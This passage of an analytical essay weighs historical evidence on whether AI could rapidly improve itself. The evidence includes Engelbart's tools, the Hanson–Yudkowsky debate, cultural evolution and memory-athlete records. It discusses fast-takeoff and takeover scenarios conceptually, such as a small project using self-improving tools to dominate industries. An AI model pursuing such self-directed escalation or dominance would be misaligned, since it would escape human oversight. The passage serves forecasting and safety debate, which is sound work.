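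Nielsen (2015), in notes on the proposal, highlights why Engelbart expected large effects. Complex skills are made of simpler ones, which are themselves made of simpler ones, so a small improvement in a basic skill can change everything that depends on it. Nielsen's example is Scrivener, a writing program that keeps research notes and draft text in separate places. Any disciplined writer could do the same by hand, but the program makes it easy, and Nielsen thinks this improves the whole process of writing.

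Engelbart also planned for feedback. He recommended that the researchers start by helping computer programmers, partly because the researchers needed to write programs themselves, so whatever made programmers more effective would speed up work on the next set of tools. In 1968, his team demonstrated a working system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals.

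Forty years later, Hanson used this history to argue against a sudden AI takeoff. He imagined a company called UberTool that uses a set of tools to improve those same tools, keeps the results to itself, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. Engelbart came closer to this than anyone else Hanson knew of, because he had a skilled team and had understood the most powerful invention of his century early and in detail. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Its tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

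Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did not improve the mental processes responsible for most intellectual work. Cutting and pasting is much easier on a computer than on a typewriter, but a writer's main work is coming up with good sentences and arguments, which happens out of sight in the brain. If typing is a tenth of the work, making it effortless would raise output by only 11%. In Yudkowsky's own example, a writer may seem 20% more productive but be only 2% better at the kind of thinking that leads to new tools.

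He compared this with an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. If such a compiler optimises its own code and becomes 20% faster, it can search for more improvements in the time it has. This raises the total gain to 24%, then to 24.8%, but never above 25%.

His figures correspond to values of the recursion factor k, which is the size of each improvement divided by the size of the one that made it possible. The totals here are sums of the successive gains.

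| Yudkowsky's example | Successive gains | k | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compiler that processes its own code | 20%, 4%, 0.8%, … | 0.2 | 25% |
| A toolmaker with a word processor | 20%, 2%, … | 0.1 | about 22% |
| A team with better tools | 50%, 10%, 1%, … | 0.2, then 0.1 | about 61% |

The value for the word processor assumes that a toolmaker who thinks 2% better produces 2% better tools. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work his tools would reach, he would also have overestimated k tenfold. A process that he expected to have a k of 1.1, and so to grow without limit, would have a k of 0.11, and its follow-on gains would add about an eighth to the first improvement.

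An AI would be different because the hidden part of its thinking is also software. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine that every click of Engelbart's mouse had raised the user's IQ by one point. He thought the team might then have achieved runaway self-improvement.

Hanson thought the estimates were far too low. He asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that office work was the wrong measure, and that the only gains that count are those used to make the next tools. That is correct by definition, but neither of them had measured such gains. All the percentages in the table are invented, and Yudkowsky admitted that he was inferring a lot from a single paper by Engelbart.

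The share of mental work that tools can help with also varies by task. In long multiplication, for example, only the brain could keep track of the partial results until people could write them down. Yudkowsky's 2% may be about right for writing essays but far too low for research that consists mostly of calculation.

He also gave an explanation for Engelbart's failure that does not involve the brain, which is that a small team gets almost all of its technology from outside. If the team produces only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up that progress by 0.5%, which divides k by 100. The world's toolmakers together produce all the progress they use, so this reduction does not apply to them. Burtsev's two laboratories, whose gains last only in combination, are a similar case.

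Yudkowsky granted that computer mice did take over the world, through what he called "a broad slow cascade". So what happened to Engelbart's team is decent evidence against a small project getting ahead of everyone else with better tools. It is much weaker evidence about how far a whole field could improve itself with the equipment it has. That question is hard to answer from the history of computing, because the field kept adding people and machines.

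### Which past cases are similar enough

Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the thinking process matter more than ordinary inventions, the biggest increases in growth should have come with them. Hanson counted three strong transitions in the human past: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The growth rate seemed to jump by a similar amount each time, but Yudkowsky's theory appeared to predict a much bigger jump for the first. It also appeared to imply that writing caused the second and scientific thinking caused the third. Hanson thought it more plausible that farming led to writing than the reverse, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without causing an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry began when networks of specialists formed.

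Yudkowsky objected that population and output are poor measures of how well a process searches for better designs. If a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better, and the supply of prey is fixed, it will replace the old kind and there will be fewer wolves, even though the design has improved. He added that farming mattered to his theory because it put perhaps a hundred times as many brains to work and, even more importantly, because its surpluses could support specialised professions.

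In an earlier comment, Yudkowsky had said that Hanson was reading a little too much into Yudkowsky's theory. Hanson replied sharply, asking why anyone should worry that a future change to the thinking process will increase growth if past changes did not line up with past increases. That is a good question, but Hanson's data can't answer it. Of his three transitions (the arrival of humans, farming, and industry), only the first changed the design of the brain, and Hanson said he didn't know enough about the first humans to comment on it.

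This reflects a disagreement about how to forecast. Hanson prefers the outside view, which means predicting a new case from the results of similar past cases and setting aside the details that make it seem special. Psychologists have good evidence that this often works. People who try to picture how and when they will do their Christmas shopping usually expect to finish earlier than they do, and they predict more accurately if they recall when they finished last year. For AI, Hanson used past jumps in economic growth, and in 2008 he took them to suggest that the next jump would bring a world economy that doubles every week to every month.

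Yudkowsky appeals to the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so it seemed that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the pattern came from years when the US central bank was holding inflation down. When the bank stopped doing so, employers and workers began to expect inflation and plan for it, and the pattern shifted. Lucas concluded that an observed pattern may fail when a new policy changes the behaviour that produced it, so forecasters should model the behaviour itself.

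Yudkowsky treats the speed of human progress as a regularity of this kind, produced by brains of constant design. He asks what would happen if researchers thought a million times faster. They could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and in less than a day they would experience as much time as passed between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing. Hardly anyone would still expect their next generation of computers to take 18 months just because it always had. The example shows that a trend can break when the thinkers change, but not that better software on the same chips would change an AI's thinking by anything like that much.

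The Lucas critique also gives a reason to distrust an old curve without supplying a new one. Hanson complained that it is far too easy to invent new theories and concepts. He said people should show that theirs work on familiar problems before applying them to the distant future. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave a lot of room for error. He claimed only rough predictions for his own model, such as that progress should speed up.

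Those rough predictions vary with how deeply a change alters the brain. Yudkowsky expected that if a series of drugs each raised everybody's IQ by five points, the economy might double in about seven years instead of fifteen. He objected to forecasting the same one-month doublings whether the next great innovation was such a drug or an AI that rewrites itself. Hanson answered that his figure was an average over all the possibilities, and that he did not expect the same growth in each case.

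The outside view has another problem, which Yudkowsky called "reference class tennis" in a 2010 post, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Everyone who uses it seems to pick a different set of past cases, or reference class, and gets a different answer. The futurist Ray Kurzweil extended the past growth of computing power, while Hanson used farming and industry. An online commenter grouped the idea of an AI takeoff with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had come true 0% of the time. The sceptics of self-improving AI have the same problem, since Caplan looked at clever adults and Chollet at civilisation. Yudkowsky saw no way for two people to continue the discussion once each had declared their own class the obvious one, whereas people with rival theories of the causes can at least check them against evidence.

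He does suggest that the outside view is safe to use when a new case is very much like past ones, as this year's Christmas shopping is like last year's. The method should do worse when a new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't settle how different an AI would be. Someone who compares anatomy will find all human cases alike and AI far from them, but someone who compares research problems may find that an AI looking for better algorithms has a lot in common with people doing the same.

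In a reply to Yudkowsky's post, Hanson said that he had done much more than project past jumps, and that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. He cared about how well people have tested the concepts they use. During the 2008 debate, he had also estimated a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series of growth jumps would not continue roughly as before.

Some later writers have tried to keep the outside view without the disputes over which reference class is right. *Model Combination and Adjustment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends using several reference classes and speaking of "an outside view" instead of "the" outside view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) values outside-view models mainly as a check on detailed technical ones, which may all share the same errors. It describes a framework by the researcher Tom Davidson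 that estimates when human-level AI will arrive from the track record of technological projects in general. A formal method like this makes its assumptions visible, but someone still has to choose them. The framework's central estimate ranges from the middle of the century to as early as the 2030s, depending on what counts as one attempt and how fast the inputs to research grow.

### People and their tools as one system

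Yudkowsky's argument depends on treating the brain as the thing that does the improving. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, Engelbart instead studied people together with the language, artefacts and methods they have trained to use. On this view, everyone is already augmented, and the practical question is how to improve the whole system. People have rewritten a large part of that system many times. For example, they replaced Roman numerals with Arabic ones, which changed how they calculate, not just what they know.

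If this is the right unit, self-improvement has been under way for thousands of years. Hanson made a similar point when he asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to mental architecture. Many inventions have widened the range of things that people can deliberately improve, and each addition helped people improve the others. Current usage supports Hanson's view. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a paper on AI systems that learn to forecast real events, defines recursive self-improvement as compounding, where each round's results become the next round's input. Science fits that definition even though no scientist has redesigned a brain.

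Yudkowsky did not deny that humanity has raced ahead of the rest of the biosphere, but he held that inventing agriculture differs from rewriting one's own code, and that people should distinguish the two before arguing about whether their effects are similar. That seems right, and the difference remains even under a broad definition that treats people and their tools as one system, because that system still contains the brain, which nobody could redesign. How much this held the system back depends on how much of the work of improvement the brain has to do.

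Yudkowsky supports this with two comparisons. He argues that telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would achieve nothing, so the brain must contribute far more than the instruction does. He also argues that no training can turn a randomly chosen person into Einstein, so small inborn differences outweigh all the self-help books of the twentieth century. But a human brain without language or inherited knowledge would not produce physics either. Removing one of two necessary ingredients shows only that it is necessary, not how much it contributes. The Einstein example is more useful because it compares two realistic changes, but it covers only the training people have tried so far, not the best training possible.

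### Access to the code without understanding it

Even if the brain was the bottleneck, an AI that can alter its own code may not know what to alter. Hanson wrote that the mere ability to change the thinking process need not bring "anything like the wisdom to usefully make such changes". Yudkowsky himself gave the example of EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that could modify its own rules of thumb, and even the rules it used for modifying them, but soon ran out of useful changes. He blamed its lack of insight. His argument for rapid self-improvement therefore concerns an AI that fully understands its own design, which is a much stronger condition than being able to change its own code.

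Present AI systems do not meet this condition. Neither a model nor its developers can read its weights the way a programmer reads source code. A person likewise cannot look inside her own brain and see how her memory works.

Yet developers routinely improve AI systems without fully understanding them. They change the training method, train a new version and measure whether it does better. An AI that is good at research can do the same. It can test a change on a copy, discard the failures and try again, and a small experiment may take hours. A geneticist who altered a human brain would have to wait about eighteen years for the child to grow up, and could not ethically run the experiment anyway. So AI might still be able to redesign itself in a way people could not, even without full self-understanding, although trial and error takes computing power, which is limited when the chips are fixed.

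The position that no precedent applies to AI is hard to test, because someone who holds it can explain away any historical evidence. Yudkowsky acknowledged this weakness. He called his reasoning in the 2008 essay "mere analogic reasoning", and he could not think of a past case in which a causal argument like his had clearly contradicted a trend and the outcome had shown which was right.

AI development may provide a test. If the protected interpreter explains why human gains stayed modest, then improvements to an AI's scaffold, which leave the model unchanged, should lead to few further improvements, much as Engelbart's tools did. Improvements that an AI makes to training methods or model design should lead to more. If researchers measured k for both kinds of change and found about the same value, the fact that nobody could rewrite the brain would be a weak reason to disregard the human record.

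## The case that the record shows large unused capacity on fixed hardware

If the brain stayed the same while people went from stone tools to calculus and spacecraft, then the people who made stone tools were using only a small part of what their brains could do. This turns the sceptics' evidence around. They take the unchanged brain as a sign that minds improve slowly on fixed hardware, but it may instead mean that fixed hardware can hold an enormous reserve that only better methods release. The argument runs as follows:

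1. The brain has hardly changed since people had only simple tools.
2. What people can do has grown enormously since then.
3. Most of the growth came from better software, meaning the language, knowledge and methods that people learn.
4. So early brains did far less than their hardware allowed.
5. Today's AI systems are also far from the best use of their chips, so better software could improve them enormously.

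The stability of the brain and the growth in what people can do are both close to observations. In Patel's interview *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, discusses a small group that began spreading across Eurasia about 70,000 years ago. Researchers have found no obviously big change in DNA that would explain its success. The growth in what people can do has no agreed unit, but a moon landing is a large advance on a hand axe by any sensible measure.

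The claim that software caused the growth is an inference, because the number of people and their stock of tools grew as well. The claim about AI is inferred by analogy and is the weakest step, since early humans may have been much further from the limits of their hardware than AI is now. The argument also addresses only how much improvement fixed hardware allows. People took tens of thousands of years to use their spare capacity, so its size alone doesn't imply a fast takeoff.

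### Two versions of the argument

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, points out that "our one brain design, without modification" was enough for people to invent farming, science, computers and rockets, although none of these has much to do with life on the African savannah. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a way of learning that is compact enough for the human genome to specify and that AI developers have yet to find. He guesses that an AI with this core could match a person while running on about one gaming graphics card, and that training it would take only a thousandth of the computation that went into large language models in 2022.

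If that is right, today's data centres have vast unused capacity. But the guess comes from Byrnes's views about what the brain computes, and the historical record can't confirm it. History shows that the brain's way of learning can lead to rockets, given enough people and time, but not how few chips could do the same.

Byrnes also thinks that developers can't reach this reserve by refining language models, because it requires a different kind of AI. Once that kind of AI becomes impressive at all, he expects it to need at most 30 person-years of further research to far exceed human ability. He differs from Yudkowsky, who stressed AI systems that improve their own design. Byrnes replies that an AI good enough at research to do this would already have made most of the leap. If Byrnes is right, one discovery could release a large reserve quickly, and takeoff could be fast even with a low recursion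 factor.

Yudkowsky also compares brains with computers directly. He estimates very roughly that a brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, since it has about 10¹⁴ connections that can each be active 100 times a second. The chess program Deep Rybka 3 played far better than Garry Kasparov on 2.8 billion operations per second, about 3.6 million times fewer. Yudkowsky concludes that the brain's methods are probably no closer to the best possible software than its neurons are to the physical limits of hardware.

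Part of that gap is due to hardware, though. Kasparov's brain couldn't run Deep Rybka, because neurons are so slow that a brain can take only about 100 sequential steps per second, and a chess program relies on very long sequences of steps. A chip can run any program that fits in its memory, so the comparison is more useful when both programs run on the same chip. A language model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion operations to produce each word or piece of a word. If it multiplies two small numbers without using a calculator program, it performs all those operations to do what the chip can do in one.

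There is good evidence, independent of human history, that AI systems waste most of their hardware when doing exact calculation. For work such as scientific research, nobody knows what the most efficient program would look like, so nobody can say how far present systems are from it. The human record would be most valuable for such work, but only if the growth in human achievement came from using the brain better.

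### Knowledge and the ability to solve new problems

In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich instead attributes that growth to people learning from each other, which let a group's "collective brain" gather and recombine ideas such as the wheel, the screw and writing. People born later could do more because there was more knowledge for them to learn. On this view, a modern engineer isn't much better than a Stone Age hunter at solving a problem that nobody has solved before.

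He supports this with stories of European explorers who became stranded and starved in places where local people had lived well for thousands of years. The explorers came from societies with far more technology, but they didn't know which local plants were safe or how to prepare them, and they couldn't work it out in time. These cases show how little a clever adult can achieve without the right inherited knowledge, though they aren't a clean test of intelligence, because hunger and lack of time would make anyone worse at solving problems.

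Bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide, shows how such knowledge builds up. Henrich told Patel that rinsing the root improves its taste, but people who eat it this way slowly accumulate the poison. Populations in South America developed a longer process that removes the danger, without needing to understand the chemistry. A family that happened to prepare its cassava more thoroughly would be healthier and have more children, and its neighbours would copy its habits, so the better recipe would spread. When the plant reached Africa without the recipe, people ate it badly prepared and became ill.

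The recipe is a software-only improvement because it requires no change to the brain. But a cook who learns it gets no better at inventing recipes. If most human progress was like this, the record shows that brains have plenty of room for other people's discoveries, but it is much weaker evidence about whether better software makes a mind better at discovery. Takeoff depends on discovery, because an AI that only receives new knowledge will stop improving when the supply runs out.

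Unlike recipes, algebra and calculus help people solve problems that their inventors never considered, so they increase people's ability to make discoveries as well as the stock of discoveries. Henrich's account works better for food and hunting than for modern science. Psychologists have tried to measure how far schooling has raised general ability, which is a separate question.

The comparison with other apes is also less clear than it may appear. DeLong, in *What is man that thou art mindful*, quotes Henrich's view that humans are "not so impressive" when competing against other apes at solving problems. Collins (2016), in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, describes a trained chimpanzee that often beats people at recalling the order of digits flashed briefly on a screen. Collins hints that he doubts this makes chimpanzees our equals in raw brain power, and a test of brief visual memory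 is a poor guide to the ability to invent things.

Henrich disputes that the hardware stayed constant. He told Patel that human brains have been shrinking for 10,000 years, perhaps because people began to specialise and each person needed to know less. If he is right, people achieved much more with slightly less hardware, which seems to strengthen the case for unused capacity. But by his explanation, that capacity would lie in how people divide and share knowledge rather than in individual brains, and an AI could use it only by running many copies that work together.

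Hanson draws a sceptical conclusion from a similar account. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser reproduces, he suggests that sharing culture has a threshold above which knowledge accumulates instead of disappearing about as fast as people gain it. He therefore thought a small difference in brains could be enough to cross it. He adds that the difference at first only let humans innovate faster and didn't directly make them perform better. A species can cross such a threshold only once, so the enormous growth that followed would be no reason to expect another jump like it.

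### Why accumulation was slow

People used the reserve very slowly, whatever its size, and the causes of the delay matter for AI. One cause is that everything a person has learned disappears at death unless someone else has learned it. Groups can lose knowledge too. Henrich gives the example of the Dorset, an Arctic people who probably once had better technology than the Inuit who later replaced them. As the Dorset spread out, their languages drifted apart, communities lost contact and skills disappeared.

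Learning also takes up much of a life. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes Henrich's view that humans evolved a long childhood because it keeps the brain flexible while they absorb what earlier generations knew. Among hunter-gatherers, men are fastest in their early twenties, but Henrich reports that the best hunters are between 36 and 40. An 18-year-old hunter doesn't bring home enough food to feed himself. Modern scientists also spend many years in education before they can add to what is known, and Yudkowsky counts most of this as duplicated work, because each student's brain has to rebuild the same knowledge.

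Speech makes the duplication worse because listeners have to reconstruct a speaker's thoughts from words instead of copying them directly. Yudkowsky calculates that a conversation with one statement every five seconds, continued without a break for 150,000 years, would reach about a trillion statements. An ordinary processor from 2013 could carry out 100 times as many steps in a day. A processor's step is much simpler than a statement, but the comparison suggests how few successive rounds of building on each other's ideas people have had.

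Finally, copying discourages experiment. When researchers asked Hadza hunters in Tanzania how their bows worked, the hunters understood some of the mechanics but couldn't say what would happen with a different wood, because they had only ever made bows the way they had learned. Henrich observes that changing a good method almost always makes it worse, so this caution is sensible. He also thinks many improvements began as copying mistakes.

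Most of these delays come from how brains store and pass on knowledge, not from the difficulty of the discoveries. Software can be copied exactly, and a copy doesn't need years to mature. Slow human progress is therefore weak evidence that AI progress would be equally slow, though the need to test ideas in the real world would delay both.

### Whether AI has already had this gain

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human leap came from greatly reducing the amount of learning lost at death, an enormous source of waste that AI development doesn't have. Suppose that a brain makes two small changes to itself every second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Most animals lose nearly all of this learning when they die, and only a slight change in the species' genes remains. If human culture saves just one part in 10,000, it preserves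 about 120,000 changes per generation, compared with one from evolution. This assumes that a change in a brain is worth about as much as a change in the genes, but the gap is so large that the exact figure hardly matters.

AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the result, rather than training billions of small models and deleting them to make one slight change to the next design. Pope therefore sees no similar reserve for an AI to release. He still thinks takeoff could be fast if AI systems speed up AI research or learn to collect useful new training data for themselves, but he expects a smaller jump than the one culture gave humans.

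His explanation may be too simple. Young animals of many species learn by imitating adults, so animals were passing on some of what they learned long before humans appeared. Perhaps the decisive change was language with grammar, or something else that made much more knowledge worth passing on. If scientists don't know what started the human leap, they can't be sure that AI has already gone through a similar one.

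A simpler reason to think that AI has already made much of this gain is that a language model trained on human text starts with calculus, chemistry and the design of spacecraft, because people have written about them. Human progress from hand axes to calculus may therefore correspond to progress that AI makes during training, and be only weak evidence about how much further AI can go. Someone who accepts this should consider the human record more likely than they otherwise would under the hypothesis that AI is close to a ceiling. If that probability rises from 0.3 to 0.5 in the earlier illustration, the record moves even odds only to about 45:55, instead of 33:67.

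Byrnes went further in 2025 and argued that imitating human text brings powerful abilities quickly but has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. He contrasted this with children in Nicaragua who had no sign language to learn from and created one with its own grammar. But that ceiling applies only to imitation. Developers also train language models by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, and this training can reward a solution that no person has written down. Byrnes doesn't expect such training to take language models far beyond human ability, but he doesn't argue for this belief in the essay.

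Even if AI has inherited the stock of knowledge, it may gain a lot from sharing new knowledge better than people do. Yudkowsky suggests that humans may be only 1% of the way past the communication threshold. He also gives the counterargument that going from no sharing to 1% could matter far more than going from 1% to 99%. A toy calculation shows how both can be true. Let a group's progress equal the number of minds multiplied by the share of each mind's work that others can build on:

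- 100 million minds that share nothing: 0
- 100 million minds that share 1%: 1,000,000
- 1,000 minds that share everything: 1,000
- 100 million minds that share 99%: 99,000,000

A small group of perfect sharers could not overtake humanity, which supports Hanson's doubts about a single project. But with fixed hardware, the number of minds stays the same, and better sharing still multiplies progress by 99. The 1% is a guess, and real progress surely doesn't rise in proportion to sharing. Even so, a one-time gain may be very large.

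Current AI systems also retain less of what they learn than Pope's argument suggests. A language model's weights normally don't change while people use it. If one copy works out a better method during a conversation, the method is lost when the conversation ends unless somebody saves it, much as a person's unshared knowledge is lost at death. Better software can fix this. The copy can write the method in a file that all the others read, or developers can train the method into the weights and distribute the new version. This training has to be done only once for every copy to have the skill, whereas each human student has to learn it separately.

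Henrich told Patel that AI had great potential to expand the collective brain, but he worried that it might copy too well. Many human innovations came from mistakes and chance meetings, and a population of identical AIs might have too few of either. He agreed that running many different variants could solve this. On a fixed set of chips, however, each variant takes computing power from the others, so an AI population would have to give up some speed to keep its variety.

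## How far memory techniques and practice raise a single skill

If ordinary brains have a lot of unused capacity, hard training should bring some of it out. Memory is a good skill to test this on because people can train it without paper or teammates, so any gain comes from the unaided mind. The scores are also exact, since a person either repeats a digit correctly or doesn't.

### The method of loci

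One of the oldest memory techniques is the method of loci (Latin for "places"), also known as the memory palace. The ancient Greeks and Romans used techniques of this kind to deliver long speeches from memory. Suppose a woman wants to remember the words *fish, ladder, candle, king, soap* in that order. Following the description in *Delaying memory decline*, she would do this:

1. Choose a fixed route through a place she knows well, such as her front door, coat rack, sofa, sink and bed.
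2. Turn each word into a vivid picture.
3. Walk the route in her head and leave one picture at each stop. A huge fish hangs on the front door, a ladder is tangled in the coats, a candle burns a hole in the sofa, a king washes up at the sink, and soap foam covers the bed.
4. To recall the list, walk the route again and name what she sees.

The route keeps the words in order, and each stop brings back its picture. *An introduction to memory competitions, records and techniques* (Wiederhold, 2025) suggests that this works because people remember objects, people and places much better than abstract information. People therefore have to turn numbers into pictures first. In one common code, 0 stands for *s* or *z*, 9 for *p* or *b*, and 4 for *r*, so 094 becomes "zebra".

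Beginners can learn the method fairly quickly. In a 2017 experiment by Martin Dresler and colleagues, people recalled many more words from a list after six weeks of training than before. According to the review *The method of loci in the context of psychological research*, Dresler's work shows that such training can reorganise large-scale brain networks, and other studies link it to changes in grey and white matter.

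A brain can only store a skill by changing physically, much as a computer changes the state of its disk when it saves a program, so these changes don't make the gain a hardware upgrade. *Hippocampal–caudate nucleus interactions support exceptional memory performance* compared 23 leading memory athletes with matched controls and found that the athletes had a larger hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory and navigation. This difference is harder to interpret, because training may have enlarged the hippocampus, or people who already had a large one may be more likely to succeed at the sport.

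### From 7 digits to 79

In the late 1970s, the psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson read random digits to a student, Steve Faloon, at one per second and asked him to repeat them in order. They made the next list one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after a mistake. Faloon, whom Ericsson describes in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* as a typical undergraduate, started with a span of 7 digits. *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) reports that he reached 38 after about six months and 70 after eighteen. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980) reports a final span of 79 after more than 230 hours of practice, a gain of about one digit for every three hours.

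Faloon was a very good long-distance runner, and on the fifth day he began to treat groups of digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He used ages and dates for groups that didn't work as times, so 893 became a very old man, aged 89.3, and 1946 became the year after the Second World War ended. For each group, he then had to remember one familiar thing instead of three or four digits.

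If he could hold seven groups of at most four digits, grouping alone would have limited him to 28 digits, fewer than he recalled. But he also planned in advance how to arrange the groups, for example two groups of four digits, then two groups of three, then a few digits that he simply repeated to himself. The plan gave each group a position, as the stops on a route do in the method of loci.

Faloon's progress stalled at around 18 digits, when he had trouble keeping more than three or four groups in order. He solved this by combining small groups into larger ones, and his span rose quickly again. When he stalled a second time, he added another level of grouping, which also worked. Anyone who had measured his memory during one of these plateaus might have mistaken the limit of his method for the limit of his brain.

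Chase and Ericsson tested two other people. They taught Faloon's system to one, another distance runner, and after about 75 hours he was ahead of where Faloon had been at that stage. The other, a woman, invented her own code, in which 9365342 meant 3 September 1965 at 3:42 pm. She never planned how to arrange her groups of digits, and after about a hundred hours she had levelled off at 18 digits. Three people are a very small sample, but the comparison suggests that the right method matters more than a few dozen extra hours of practice, and that one person can teach it to another.

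The training didn't improve Faloon's memory in general. When the researchers switched from digits to letters after three months, his span fell to about six consonants. He also almost never kept more than six digits in mind by repetition alone. Apparently, his short-term store had stayed the same size, and he had learned to put digits into long-term memory quickly enough to use it for the task. After an hour's session, he could still recall about 80% of the digits he had heard.

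Other training studies have found similarly narrow gains. In *Mental-Imagery-Based Mnemonic Training*, Luan, Kawasaki and colleagues (2022) found that this training helped young people with long-term memory tasks but not with working memory, arithmetic or fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Such narrow gains are a reason to expect a very low recursion factor, since someone who has learned to repeat 79 digits is no better than before at inventing memory systems.

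The improvement itself can be very large, though. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* concludes that there is "seemingly no limit" to memory performance with practice and a suitable system. Competitors have since gone much further on nearly the same task. The record for digits spoken at one per second rose from 128 in 2001 to 456 in 2015, according to the online list *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records*. Wikiwand's *World Memory Championships* gives a record of 660 from 2024, more than 90 times Faloon's starting span.

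### Thirty-five years of memory records

The first world memory championship took place in 1991. One of its standard events is speed cards, in which competitors memorise the order of a shuffled pack of 52 cards as fast as they can. These are some of the records in *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records*:

| Year | Time for one pack | Record holder |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 149 s | Dominic O'Brien |
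| 1992 | 55.62 s | Dominic O'Brien |
| 1994 | 42.01 s | Tom Groves |
| 1998 | 34.03 s | Andi Bell |
| 2007 | 26.28 s | Ben Pridmore |
| 2010 | 21.90 s | Simon Reinhard |
| 2016 | 19.41 s | Alex Mullen |
| 2017 | 13.96 s | Zou Lujian |
| 2018 | 12.74 s | Shijir-Erdene Bat-Enkh |

The record time fell by nearly two thirds in the first year or so, when hardly anyone had tried the event seriously. It then took 15 years to halve and another 11 to halve again. Overall, it improved almost twelvefold with no change in human brains.

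Better codes account for part of this. In the simplest code, a competitor learns one image for each card and places 52 images along the route. Many top competitors instead use person-action-object (PAO), in which each card has its own person, action and object. Three cards then make one scene, in which the first card's person performs the second card's action on the third card's object. In a two-card system, every ordered pair of cards has its own image, so the competitor has to learn 52 × 51 = 2,652 images but places only 26 of them along the route. Pridmore set a record of 24.97 seconds in 2009 with a two-card system, which Dellis, in *Speed Cards History*, believes was the first of its kind.

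But most of the improvement probably didn't depend on these advanced codes. Wiederhold notes that people can get below 30 seconds with one image per card, which is five times as fast as the first record. The advanced codes and everything else that helped competitors account for the remaining factor of about 2.4, from 30 seconds to 12.74. The newest code isn't clearly the best, either. In an interview quoted in *Speed Cards World Record 12.74 seconds*, Bat-Enkh said he used PAO, the main system his memory school in Mongolia taught first.

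Records also tend to improve when more people compete, because the best of a thousand people will usually beat the best of ten, even if they all train in the same way. Three of the last four speed-cards records came from China and Mongolia, and nobody from either country had held the record before 2017. So the table partly reflects a larger pool of competitors, and it overstates how much any one person improved.

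Many memory athletes would say that this search for talent doesn't explain most of the gain, and Wiederhold's evidence supports them. Mullen, Andrea Muzii and Enrico Marraffa all became world champions within two years of starting to compete. Marraffa said he had practised for roughly three hours a day over five months, or about 450 hours. Newcomers can now copy codes that earlier competitors spent years developing, practise with software that generates endless random packs, and aim for scores they know are possible. The effects of talent, methods and training are hard to separate, because the field grew while the methods and training improved.

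Progress seems to have slowed, although Wiederhold sees no clear sign of this for cards and digits. Nobody has officially beaten Bat-Enkh's time in a traditional competition since 2018, though Mullen has managed 12.25 seconds in Memory League, an online format. At the International Association of Memory (IAM), one of the sport's two governing bodies, the latest record in *15-minute Numbers* dates from April 2019 and the latest in *15-minute Words* from December 2016. The record for digits memorised in five minutes rose from 520 in 2016 to 616 in 2019, but only to 642 by 2024. Spoken digits are an exception to the slowdown, which the pandemic may have partly caused by disrupting competitions.

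### Where the gains run out

For competitors, the slowest part of memorising a pack of cards may now be reading it, which is Wiederhold's term for looking at the cards and turning them into images. Mullen's best time for a pack in Memory League is 11.89 seconds, and he estimates that reading takes about 9 of them. If so, even instant memorisation after reading would cut his time by only about a quarter.

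Wiederhold assumes that the brain needs at least 0.2 seconds to take in each item. This gives a rough minimum time for each code, provided that competitors take in one image at a time:

- With one image per card, 52 images take at least 10.4 seconds.
- With one image per pair, 26 images take at least 5.2 seconds.
- With one image per group of three, about 17 images would take roughly 3.5 seconds.

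A better code therefore lowers the minimum, but the number of images to learn rises steeply. A three-card code would need 52 × 51 × 50 = 132,600 images, 50 times as many as a two-card code, and would save less than two seconds. This is a clear case of diminishing returns on fixed hardware. The minimum also depends on how fast the eyes and visual brain work, which a better code can't change.

Returns also diminish as lists get longer. Across the official records, Wiederhold finds that memorisation time rises roughly as the amount of information to the power of 1.53, so twice as much information takes about 2.9 times as long. This is probably because competitors have to go back over earlier material to avoid forgetting it.

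Ordinary reading is harder to speed up than card memorisation. In a 2016 review of research on speed reading, Keith Rayner and colleagues concluded that people who read much faster than normal understand less. Competitors can prepare an image for every card in advance, which readers can't do for the meaning of sentences they have never seen. Most adults have also practised reading since childhood, while few have ever tried to memorise a pack of cards. Memory techniques may give large gains partly because the usual way of remembering digits and cards is poor. If that is typical, the first serious attempt to improve an AI system's method on some task could bring a far larger gain than any later attempt.

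Psychologists also disagree about how much practice explains. In 2014, Brooke Macnamara and colleagues combined many studies of deliberate practice (structured training designed to improve performance) and found that it accounted for well under half of the differences in performance between people. Starting ability, age and other factors must matter too, so long hours of practice won't necessarily take a person to the top.

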